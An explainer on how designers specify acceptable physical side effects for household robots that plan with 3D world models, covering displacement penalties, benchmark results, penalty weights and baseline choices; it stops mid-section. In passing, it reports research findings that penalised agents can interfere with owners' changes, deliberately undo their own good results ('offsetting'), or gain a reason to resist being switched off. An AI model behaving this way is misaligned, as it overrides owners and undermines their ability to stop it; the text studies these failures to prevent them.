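# Specifying acceptable physical side effects for agents that plan in three-dimensional world models

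## What counts as a physical side effect, and how agents plan in 3D world models

In robotics and AI safety, a side effect is a change an agent causes in its surroundings that its task did not call for. It can be harmless, like brushing a cushion out of place, or harmful, like breaking a glass. Robots that work among people's belongings routinely cause such changes, and their instructions rarely specify which ones matter. Some of these robots choose their movements using a world model, a learned model that predicts what the agent would observe, or how its internal representation of the scene would change, after a given action. Such a robot can in principle reject a movement because of its predicted side effects, but its designers must first specify which side effects are acceptable.

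### The vase and the frame problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the field its usual example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement. After each action it receives a reward, a number its designers set so that a higher total means a better job. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into its next action, to raise that total. If the designers reward only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase, because going around takes slightly longer and knocking it over doesn't lower the reward.

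Subtracting reward when a robot breaks a vase addresses only that one side effect. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. A complete list of penalties would have to cover every object in every home the robot might enter and every way of damaging each one. Some penalties would also depend on circumstances. For example, sliding a toaster along a counter is harmless unless its cord pulls down a lamp.

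Amodei and colleagues suspected that the side-effects problem is linked to the frame problem, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) draws the same connection. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in a 1969 paper, when AI programs reasoned with logical statements about the world. A programmer could write that moving a box changes the box's position, but the program could not infer from this that the vase stays where it was or that the walls keep their colour. The programmer also had to write down every fact that each action leaves unchanged. The side-effects problem is similar, but it concerns what should stay unchanged. Someone who asks for a box assumes, without saying so, that the vase and walls should stay intact. A good world model eases the frame problem because it predicts what will stay the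 same without anyone writing it down, but the side-effects problem remains because even a perfect prediction that the vase will break doesn't determine whether breaking it is acceptable.

Irreversible change is too broad a category to replace the list. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible change would forbid both. But making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the broken eggs are part of the task and not a side effect.

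Not every side effect is bad, but Amodei and colleagues expect them to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them and a random change is more likely to make them worse than better. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) sorts the unwelcome ones by severity, from mild effects that people can largely ignore to safety-critical failures, and by whether the agent could have finished its task without them. For example, a robot that pushes a box over a rug may dirty the rug. If there is no other route, somebody has to decide whether moving the box is worth a dirty rug.

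### Three ways to fetch a mug

In a hypothetical example, a household robot is told to fetch a mug from the far end of a kitchen and has three plans available.

| Plan | Time | Effect on the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 s | Pushes a toaster 20 cm |
| B | 20 s | Moves a chair aside and puts it back |
| C | 15 s | 10% chance of knocking over and breaking a glass, which would then lie 15 cm away |

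Plan A is the fastest. Its side effect is certain but mild, and anyone can undo it. Plan B takes eight seconds longer and leaves the kitchen as it was, but it temporarily puts a chair where someone might be walking. Plan C will most likely leave the kitchen unchanged, but it has a one in ten chance of a permanent side effect. Many people would pick A, but someone whose toaster is hot or near the edge of the counter would not, and the instruction "Fetch the mug" doesn't specify which plan to choose.

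### The planning loop

A robot with a planner compares several possible futures before it moves, while a robot with only a policy goes directly from camera image to movement. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's recent version of this planning loop.

1. The robot's cameras photograph the scene, and an encoder (a neural network) compresses the images into a latent state $z_t$, a long list of numbers.
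2. The planner proposes many candidate sequences of $H$ actions.
3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the latent state after the first action, takes that prediction as its next input, predicts the state after the second action, and so on. The resulting series of predicted states is a rollout.
4. The planner scores each rollout.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence.
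6. The cameras photograph the scene again and the loop starts over, so that errors in the last prediction do not pile up unchecked.

In RoboJEPA the score is a distance. The user supplies a single image of the finished scene, the encoder turns it into a goal state $z_g$, and the planner searches for the action sequence

$$a^{\star}_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \lVert \hat z_{t+H}(a_{t:t+H-1}) - z_g \rVert_1$$

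where $\hat z_{t+H}$ is the last predicted state of the rollout and the double bars add up the absolute differences, number by number. The search uses the cross-entropy method: the planner draws random action sequences, keeps the best-scoring few, draws new ones in their neighbourhood, and repeats. On a real arm, with no training for the particular tasks, the largest RoboJEPA model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials.

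This score acts as a crude, unintended penalty on side effects. The goal image presumably shows the mug in its new place and the toaster in its old one, so a rollout that ends with the toaster 20 cm to the left should lie further from the goal. How much further depends on how the encoder represents toasters, and if the toaster is outside the image, moving it doesn't change the score.

The loop also works reliably only for nearby targets. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested planners that predict five steps ahead. These planners ranked actions reliably only for targets five to ten steps away, while whole tasks took 16 to 53 steps. When the learned model was replaced with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. Better prediction alone would not have solved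 the problem, because the score undervalues good steps that don't bring the scene closer to the goal.

Plan B opens with such a step, because pulling the chair aside makes the kitchen look less like the goal image. The robot returns the chair only at the end, so a short rollout from the start would show the chair being moved but not returned. Real robot arms face the same difficulty. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested an arm on six kinds of task, including opening a drawer that was blocked until the robot moved a cup. Planning with Meta's earlier model V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 24 of 120 trials. A planner that also learned, from practice on the robot, which intermediate goals it could reach succeeded in 64. Current planners of this type therefore do not usually compare plans A, B and C in full. Assuming that they do is a useful idealisation,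 because it separates the question of which plan people would want from the question of what a planner can find.

### Simulators, latent models and video models

Robots can also get predictions from a physics simulator, which programmers write by hand from equations for motion and contact. These simulators are still widely used. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced Isaac Lab 3.0, its newest robot-learning simulator, in November 2026, as researchers turned from simulated walking to delicate jobs such as aligning gears and connecting cables. A simulator makes side effects easier to measure because it stores every object's position numerically, so the toaster's displacement can be calculated by subtraction. However, someone has to build the kitchen in the simulator. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) adds that policies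 trained in hand-coded simulators often perform poorly on real hardware, because the simulated visuals and physics differ from the real ones.

Latent world models learn from recordings and predict only the latent state. Meta announced V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. Later models in the same line include the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and RoboJEPA (October 2026), which Zholus and colleagues trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, in sizes up to 8 billion parameters. DINO-WM (2024) similarly trains a predictor on top of an existing image encoder, DINOv2, which it leaves unchanged. The Dreamer models, whose fourth version appeared in 2025, learn their own representation and then train a policy on latent rollouts.

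Planning in latent space is attractive because it is fast. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds of planning per action, while comparable planning with generated pixels takes about four minutes. RoboJEPA has reduced planning time to several seconds for a multi-step plan, using several processors in parallel. But latent states are hard to interpret. No entry is labelled "toaster", so a designer who wants to penalise the toaster being moved must first find a way to read its position from the latent state.

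Video world models predict the pixels themselves, so a person can watch a predicted accident. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) is a family of models that handle language, images, video, sound and robot actions together. The same network can generate video, predict what an action will do, or act as a policy. NVIDIA added four models in November 2026, two of which blur the distinction between simulator and world model. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* that one leaves contacts to a conventional physics simulator and only generates the camera images from the result, while the other predicts the images directly from the commands to a robot's 59 joints.

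Google's Veo line generates video with sound, and NVIDIA's comparisons use version 3.1. Google has since released a separate generator, Gemini Omni. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a version in November that makes 15-second clips. A generator prompted with text and images becomes a world model for a robot only after engineers make it respond to the robot's actions. Genie 4, which Google previewed in October 2026, is a step toward this because it uses Gemini Omni to produce scenes that a user can walk through and alter.

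All of these models predict three-dimensional scenes, but most have no explicit map of them. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies models that reconstruct the scene in 3D as a separate type, alongside latent and video models.

### Choosing actions, training a policy, testing a policy

Robot builders use world models in three ways, and a rule about side effects enters each at a different place. When the model helps to choose actions, the rule belongs in the planner's score, and the robot's owner can change it from one kitchen to the next. The planner doesn't have to generate the candidate actions itself. Alrasheed and colleagues had a world model choose among actions proposed eight at a time by a VLA policy (a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements). Success rose from 65% to 77% across 16 tasks. The choice was based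 on progress towards the goal, but the same setup could in principle reject an action that would topple a glass.

When developers use a world model to train a policy, they build the rule about acceptable side effects into the reward or the choice of training examples, and the policy then applies what it learned in every home. Google is exploring this kind of use for Genie 4. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a project in which a language model writes detailed prompts for Genie 4, which then generates footage of robots at work as training material.

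The third use of a world model is testing. A finished policy acts inside the model, and someone counts how often it completes the task and what it breaks. The side-effect rule is then used only to score the policy. It doesn't change the robot's behaviour, though a bad score may prevent the robot from being deployed. The score is only as reliable as the model's predictions, and good-looking video doesn't guarantee that those are accurate. Shang and colleagues compared 14 models in all three roles and found that high visual quality did not reliably correspond to usefulness for robot tasks.

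### What changes outside a gridworld

Much of the early research on side effects used gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In one board from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the way to the goal. If the agent takes the shortest path, it pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. If it takes a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent passes the test if it takes the longer path. Several things that are hard in a kitchen are easy on this board. They are often easy in a world of text and files too, where a backup can restore what an agent deletes.

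Two states of a board can be identical, but no two moments in a kitchen quite are, so a rule against change in a kitchen needs a measure of how much has changed. That measure depends on how the kitchen is described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is an unchanging feature of the room under one description and constantly changing under another.

The effects of contact are harder still to predict. A push on the board always moves a box by one cell, but the effect of pushing a glass depends on friction and on the height of the touch. The glass slides if it is pushed low down and tips if it is pushed near the rim. World models seem to learn this late. In simulated kitchens, Zholus and colleagues found that RoboJEPA models could steer the gripper to a given position after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training. Getting around an obstacle took between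 $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$, and no model could push an object towards a target below roughly $10^{22}$. Side effects such as a shoved toaster or a toppled glass belong with this last task, because they also involve pushing objects.

A gridworld agent typically receives the whole board at every step, while a robot has a camera or two, and its own arm often blocks the view. Objects that leave the view may also disappear from the world model's predictions. *Learning 3D Persistent Embodied World Models*, by Zhou, Du and colleagues, shows a video model's rollouts in which a painting and a table vanish once they are out of view, and the room turns into a different one. The paper addresses this by collecting the predicted images in a 3D map and feeding the map back into the model. The weakness could be serious for plan A, since the toaster may go out of view just as the arm pushes it.

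The board also has no good counterpart to breakage. A box in a corner is stuck but intact. A robot can move a toaster back after shifting it 20 cm, but it cannot turn shards back into a glass by moving them.

Finally, doing nothing is simple to define on a board. Krakovna and colleagues give their agents a special action with the same effect as being switched off for one step, and several general formulas for penalising an agent's impact compare the actual world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. A physical robot has no such neutral action. Amodei and colleagues note that stopping suddenly may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. If the kitchen robot cuts power to its arm on the way back, it may drop the mug. If it freezes with its motors on, the mug is safe, but in plan B the chair stays in the middle of the floor.

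## Measuring how much an agent has moved

The simplest way to specify acceptable side effects is to penalize the robot more the farther it moves objects that aren't part of the task. Nobody has to list the possible accidents, because the penalty depends only on each object's position before and after the robot acts.

Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, trained a simulated household robot with such a penalty. The robot drives to an object, picks it up with a jointed arm and carries it to a given spot, using a depth camera and the coordinates of its target. The original reward $r_t$ covers only this task and includes a bonus for the pick-up. Ni and colleagues changed it to

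$$r'_t = r_t + \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the summed distance, at step $t$, of all the other objects from their starting positions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They used $\lambda = 15$, so a step that pushes a toaster 20 cm away costs 3 points of reward. A later step that pushes it back earns the 3 points again.

Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, the bracketed terms cancel in pairs. The sum contains $-d_1$ from the first step and $+d_1$ from the second, and so on, until only $d_0 - d_T$ remains. Nothing has moved at the start, so $d_0 = 0$ and

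$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \lambda\, d_T$$

The penalty therefore depends only on where objects end up. The robot can pull a chair aside, as in plan B, and incur no penalty if it puts the chair back. Trained robots learned to do this, and in about 5% of test episodes they moved an object and then returned it to roughly its old place.

The penalty for moving an object and the reward for putting it back cancel exactly only if every step counts equally. Ni and colleagues used standard discounting, multiplying the reward at step $t$ by $0.99^t$. The reward for putting an object back is therefore smaller than the original penalty, and an agent that keeps an object out of place for 20 steps still incurs about 18% of the full penalty. Discounting also reduces the penalty for late accidents. Shoving a toaster at the end of a 200-step episode incurs about 13% of the penalty for shoving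 it at the beginning.

A designer could instead add up all movement. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), a set of 100 simulated household activities, allows displacement to be measured either as a total accumulated over time or as the difference between two moments, such as the start and the end. Under the accumulated measure, putting a chair back doubles the penalty instead of cancelling it.

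### Why the penalty has to come late

Ni and colleagues trained the robot in 19 simulated scenes and tested it in five others, with objects it had not handled before. An episode counted as a success without disturbance if the robot delivered its object and the combined distance between the other objects' starting and final positions was less than about 1 cm. Each figure below is an average over five training runs of 45 million steps.

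| Training | Success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Lagrangian method | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Task reward first, penalty later | 80.1% | 46.5% |

Improving the robot's performance on the task did little to help it avoid disturbance. The earlier system that Ni and colleagues improved on succeeded in 61.7% of episodes, and in 29.8% without disturbance. Their better network and longer training raised the first figure by 21 points but the second by fewer than six, so a smaller share of the successes was free of disturbance.

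Penalising disturbance from the start was much worse. Ni and colleagues ran this version 20 times, counting variants with extra training signals, and in 16 of the runs the robot succeeded less than 10% of the time. In those failed runs it still picked up the target in 94% of episodes, but it usually ended the episode about seven steps later. They attribute this to the penalty discouraging exploration. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, so when it carries a pot through a cluttered room it mostly knocks things over, and it is penalised long before it first completes a delivery. Collecting the pick-up bonus and stopping scores better than anything else it has tried, so training reinforces stopping, and the robot never learns that a careful delivery would score higher.

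The remedy was to train for 20 million steps without the penalty and then for 25 million with it. When the penalty began, the robot could already deliver objects and only had to adjust how it did so. The Lagrangian method, which automatically tunes the penalty's weight to keep disturbance under a limit, did far worse, and it failed completely when the weight started at 15. But it seems to have had no penalty-free first stage, so its worse results may be due more to when the penalty began than to how the weight was set.

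Even the best robots disturbed something in roughly two out of five successful episodes, though nearly all successes involved less than a metre of total displacement. Training the robot to predict whether its next action would disturb something sped up learning, but raised the final figure only from 46.5% to 47.1%.

A planner can add the same penalty to the score of each rollout without having to learn how to behave under it. But its rollouts are often too short to include the reduction in the penalty for putting a chair back.

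### Disturbance and collision

A robot that drives into a wall has collided with it but has disturbed nothing, because the wall hasn't moved. Ni and colleagues chose to penalise disturbance partly for convenience, since a simulator can measure it by comparing positions, while detecting collisions requires contact forces. They also argued that a robot that learns from camera images can't learn much about contacts that leave no visible trace.

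A robot can also disturb an object without touching it. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, recorded both contact with and movement of an object that a simulated arm was supposed to leave alone. The arm ran π0.5, a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Agarwal counted any movement beyond 1 mm, a rule from the benchmark introduced with *VLSA* (2025). The robot had touched the object in 82% of the episodes that this rule flagged. That share fell to 48% when Agarwal added a safety filter that steers the arm away from the object. In the remaining episodes, something else presumably moved the object, such as another object that the robot had pushed.

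Contact is a poor measure of harm in a home. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, point out that a robot fetching something from a bed may touch the mattress, and that in a crowded space it may have to move things to reach its target. They record a violation for a chopping board or a box only if the object falls, causes some other hazard or ends up more than 10 cm from where it was. That limit is a hundred times Agarwal's, so a mug nudged by 2 cm would pass their test but fail Agarwal's.

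The choice of threshold matters less when the disturbances are large. Without the filter, the median disturbance in Agarwal's tests on stationary objects was 148 mm, and more than nine in ten exceeded 10 mm. But a yes-or-no count hides severity at any threshold. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, criticise earlier benchmarks for treating a 2 mm nudge to a cup the same as a sweep that knocks it off the table. Their measure counts any object that moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). This excludes the 2 mm nudge but still counts a 2 cm nudge and a fall as one event each. Ni and colleagues' summed distance grows with severity, but it is the same for ten objects pushed 2 cm each as for one pushed 20 cm. *HumanCLAW* (2026) avoids this by reporting the number of displaced objects and their average displacement separately.

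### What newer robots achieve

Recent work mostly starts from vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which learn by imitating demonstrations and can be trained without a displacement penalty. Li and colleagues tested three of them on 80 simulated tasks in homes and offices. The best one, π0.5, completed 61% of its trials in cluttered scenes, and 48% without disturbing another object or pressing hard on the furniture. In uncluttered scenes the figures were 70% and 66%. About four in five of its successes in clutter were clean, compared with three in five for Ni and colleagues' best robots, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison. Adding six obstacles roughly tripled the collision rate, and adding more made little further difference.

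Demonstrations can teach a model to avoid obstacles. Li and colleagues trained one copy of π0.5 only on scenes where a motion planner had steered around obstacles, and another on the same number of uncluttered scenes. On 12 tasks in clutter, the first copy succeeded without a collision in 38% of trials and the second in 16%.

Policies with high success rates still cause many disturbances. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 policies on a standard set of tabletop tasks. Fifteen of them succeeded more than 90% of the time but still broke at least one safety limit in 18–28% of episodes. The limits cover force, tilt, slipping and the movement of bystander objects, which is capped at 5 mm. Without any retraining, Agarwal's filter raised the rate of success without disturbance around moving objects from 29% to 50%, while overall success changed little.

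Zero displacement is not necessarily the right target. In *MoMa-MO* (2026), a mobile robot deliberately pushed chairs, cardboard boxes and a waste bin out of its way and completed its fetching task in 44 of 50 trials. When a detour was available, pushing through and going around each succeeded in nine of ten trials, but pushing was more efficient. A large enough penalty for displacement would rule out pushing.

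### Object positions, latent states and pixels

The penalties so far rely on a simulator's record of object positions, which a learned world model doesn't provide. The easiest substitute is to penalise the difference between the starting image or latent state and the predicted one.

The difference between two images of a scene consists mostly of the robot itself. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated arm and an object independently of each other and measured how much each contributed to the distance between two images. In raw pixels, moving only the robot's hand by 5 cm added 6 to 35 times as much distance as leaving only the object off target by the task's tolerance. With learned features from several encoders, including V-JEPA 2, the ratio fell to roughly 2 to 14. They were studying the distance to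 a goal image, but a penalty on distance from the starting image would have the same bias and would penalize the robot mainly for moving its own arm.

Latent distance also stops tracking physical distance beyond a short range. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined a world model of a very simple scene, in which a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. Within 12 pixels of the goal, latent distance ranked positions almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), but over the whole scene the correlation was −0.17. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found that squared latent distance levelled off at a physical distance of about 80 arena units and decreased beyond about 120. If the same holds for objects in a kitchen, which neither study tested, a robot might be penalized less for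 shoving a toaster across the room than along the counter.

The latent state still contains information about positions. Sakib and colleagues located the object to within the task's tolerance using a linear readout, a simple formula fitted to the same features. A designer could therefore train a readout for each object and apply Ni and colleagues' penalty to the result. It is less certain that this would work on predicted states. In one of Sakib and colleagues' experiments, a planner used a learned score that tracked the distance from hand to object and then from object to goal. The planner solved 68% of the object tasks when an exact simulator supplied the predictions. With the learned world model, success fell to nearly zero because the predicted latent states didn't capture fine contact.

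Pixels can show changes that positions leave out. A puddle or scattered shards change the image even if no listed object has moved far. But a harmless shadow may change many more pixels than small damage does. Whether latent states register the damage depends on what the encoder has learned to represent.

Accurate object positions would still miss much of what people care about:

- **Breakage.** A cracked glass that stays where it was has a displacement of zero. Ni and colleagues' distance also ignores rotation. A glass 12 cm tall and 7 cm wide that tips onto its side moves its centre by only about 10 cm, half as far as the toaster in plan A.
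- **Spills and contents.** Sliding a full mug by 5 cm costs the same as sliding an empty one. Fan and colleagues use a limit of 15 degrees on the tilt of a carried object as a stand-in for spilling, and they note that detecting real spills needs additional signals.
- **Hidden objects.** A camera can't measure the displacement of something behind the robot's arm. Ni and colleagues noticed that their robots disturbed objects partly because they couldn't turn the camera to look, and gave them extra movements for this reason.

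Some simulators record more than position. Srivastava and colleagues pair their displacement measure with a count of changes in objects' states, such as whether they are soaked, stained or cooked, so a spill can be counted even if the cup doesn't move. Fan and colleagues describe another benchmark, OopsieVerse, which converts contact forces, heat and liquid into a health score from 0 to 100 for each object. This score is much closer to what an owner cares about, but someone has to set the damage parameters for every object by hand.

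### Choosing the weight

Even with perfect predictions, a displacement penalty needs a weight, and the mug example shows how much depends on it. Suppose the planner minimises

$$\text{cost} = \text{time in seconds} + w \times \text{expected displacement in metres}$$

Plan A then costs $12 + 0.2w$, and plan B costs $20$ because the chair ends up where it began. Plan C has a 10% chance of leaving a broken glass 15 cm from where it started, so its expected displacement is only 0.015 m and it costs $15 + 0.015w$.

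| Weight $w$ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 15.2 | A |
| 100 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 | C |
| 400 | 92.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 | B |

The robot chooses plan A for weights below about 16, plan C between about 16 and 333, and plan B above that. If a designer starts with a low weight and raises it to make the robot more careful, the robot will first switch to plan C, which risks the glass.

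The weight is the number of seconds the owner would wait to prevent one metre of displacement. If the owner would wait four seconds to keep the toaster from moving 20 cm, the weight is 20 and the robot chooses plan C. It would choose plan B only if the owner were willing to wait more than a minute for the sake of the toaster. With a weight that high, the robot would also take long detours to avoid nudging a chair.

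Plan C does well because the formula treats a broken glass as one that has moved 15 cm, then divides that distance by ten because the accident is unlikely. Even if the glass broke four times in five, plan C would still win for weights between about 38 and 42. Using accumulated displacement makes the problem worse. If plan B involves pulling the chair out by half a metre and pushing it back, the formula counts a full metre of movement. Plan B then never wins, and plan C wins at every weight above 16.

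A separate penalty for breakage fixes this example. If the penalty is 45 seconds times the chance that the glass breaks, plan C loses at every weight. But the planner then has to predict whether the glass will break, which it can't do from the distance the glass moves.

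## Choosing what the change is compared with

A displacement penalty usually measures how far objects are from where they were when the robot started. This works in an empty kitchen, where only the robot moves things. But suppose that while the robot is fetching a mug, the owner comes in and moves the toaster 40 cm along the counter, closer to a socket. The penalty applies no matter who moved it. With the weight that Ni and colleagues used, the robot loses 6 points of reward and can regain them by pushing the toaster back.

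The fault lies in the baseline, not in the measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues separated the two choices by writing the agent's reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline at the same moment, $d$ is any measure of the difference between the two, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines.

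### Three baselines

If the baseline is the starting state ($s'_t = s_0$), the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. One of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds is a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. When it was penalized for lost options relative to this baseline, the agent took the dish, because eating it is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and pushing the owner's toaster back is the same behaviour.

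The second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a version in which nobody switched the AI on. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, still use such a world to separate beneficial from detrimental results, so a robot that knocks over a vase counts as worse than no robot. Under this baseline, the robot is not penalized when the owner moves the toaster, because the owner would have moved it anyway.

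However, this baseline also lacks the task's intended result. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. The two penalties that clearly avoided offsetting ignored reversible changes, whereas a displacement penalty counts them.

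A designer can leave the mug itself out of the measure, as Ni and colleagues did with their target object. But if the owner then uses the mug to make tea, the kettle and the milk also end up in different places than they otherwise would have, which adds to the robot's penalty. The robot could avoid that penalty by taking the mug away again.

The third baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. This stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. If the owner moved the toaster two seconds ago, the toaster is in its new place in both the actual world and the baseline, and the robot gains nothing by taking the mug away. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested worked well on the sushi and vase boards with this baseline.

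The stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step, misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The usual remedy is to predict what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing more in either case, and to compare the predictions. The agent is then penalized for the drop, but it still has no incentive to undo its effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty.

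Plan B, which moves a chair and puts it back, scores badly for a related reason. Pulling the chair out by half a metre differs from doing nothing, and so does pushing it back. A stepwise displacement penalty therefore counts the full metre, as does the accumulated measure, under which plan B never ranks first.

The robot should therefore undo some of its changes, by closing the door and returning the chair, but should not remove the mug. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the task and using the task reward to protect the result. The robot would earn reward for as long as the mug is with the owner, not just on delivery. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other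 side effects. Some tasks, such as keeping a room tidy, have no finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest exempting whatever follows causally from completing the task, but that requires a causal model of the household that covers the owner's tea.

### What counts as doing nothing

Two of the three baselines depend on what would happen if the robot did nothing. For a physical robot, "doing nothing" could mean several things.

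| Meaning of "nothing" | Arm carrying a full glass | Car in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | With the motors off, the gripper may drop the glass | Brakes in its lane and may be hit from behind |
| Hold position | Keeps the glass up, but may block someone's way | With steering and speed fixed, leaves the road at the next bend |
| Follow a default safe policy | Sets the glass down on the nearest clear surface | Follows the lane and keeps its distance |

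A disastrous baseline hides real side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. The same problem arises with the arm if "doing nothing" means switching off the motors, because the baseline then already includes a spill. A displacement measure that includes the glass is worse, because the baseline puts the glass on the floor and the robot is penalized for keeping it safely in the air.

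Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues wrote that it represents what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, because bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause are not its side effects. Lindner and colleagues argue that it should represent a safe policy. The two baselines are the same for a household robot that has not yet set out, since staying in its dock is both the default and safe. They differ once the robot is holding the glass. The glass is in the air only because the robot lifted it, so its fall would hardly have happened anyway, and here Lindner and colleagues seem to be right. For a car that takes over from a human driver at speed, the two baselines differ from the start.

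Holding position is probably the best simple baseline for an arm, but a car needs a driving policy. Lindner and colleagues note that experts can sometimes design a safe default by hand, though this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they call the general problem unsolved. Marklund and colleagues mention another baseline, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy in 2021, in which the agent always hands the decision to a human. This works better for a car with a driver at the wheel than for an arm in an empty kitchen.

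### Two rollouts from one state

A robot that acts never observes the world in which it did nothing, so a world model has to predict that world. The planner can then compare that prediction with the rollout of each candidate plan:

1. The planner starts from the current latent state and rolls out a candidate plan $a$.
2. From the same latent state, it rolls out the baseline $\varnothing$, for example the arm holding position for the same number of steps.
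3. It reads the position of every object that isn't part of the task from the end of both rollouts and adds up the differences.

$$D(a) = \sum_i \lVert \hat p_i(a) - \hat p_i(\varnothing) \rVert$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the predicted position of object $i$. One baseline rollout serves every candidate, so the extra computation is small. Rolling out whole plans also avoids a flaw in the usual remedy for delayed damage, which assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues point out that such an agent can jump but can't plan its landing. Under the same assumption, a robot that lifts a glass would be penalized for the drop that would follow if its motors then switched off.

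Both rollouts start from the latest camera image, so the toaster is already in its new place in both. A baseline that runs from the start of the task is harder to compute, because the model would have had to predict, when the robot left its dock, that the owner would come in and move the toaster. If it didn't, the baseline still has the toaster in its old place, so the robot is penalized for the owner's action and again has an incentive to interfere. The gridworld experiments avoided this problem because the agents had a perfect model of what happens when they do nothing.

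One option is to create the comparison by editing what happened instead of predicting it from scratch. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a predicted next state, given the current state and an action. The method runs the model backwards from the observed outcome to recover the noise that would have produced it, then runs it forwards with the same noise and a different action. In a kitchen, the edited history should keep the owner's visit and remove only the robot's movements. Kim and colleagues found such models easier to learn than ordinary world models when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of actions, which is plausibly true of a room with a person in it. But the method needs an observed outcome, so it can show what the robot has already changed but not what a new plan will change.

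The model may also be least accurate on the baseline rollout. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) notes that recordings contain no evidence about actions the recorded robot never took. Robot datasets mostly show robots doing tasks. If few recordings show an arm holding still for ten seconds while a person works around it, the model has little basis for predicting that case.

### When nothing has moved

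Even a fairly accurate model can predict a large change where there is none. Suppose the robot touches nothing in a kitchen that contains 30 objects, each rollout misplaces every object by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm along each axis, and the errors in the two rollouts are independent.

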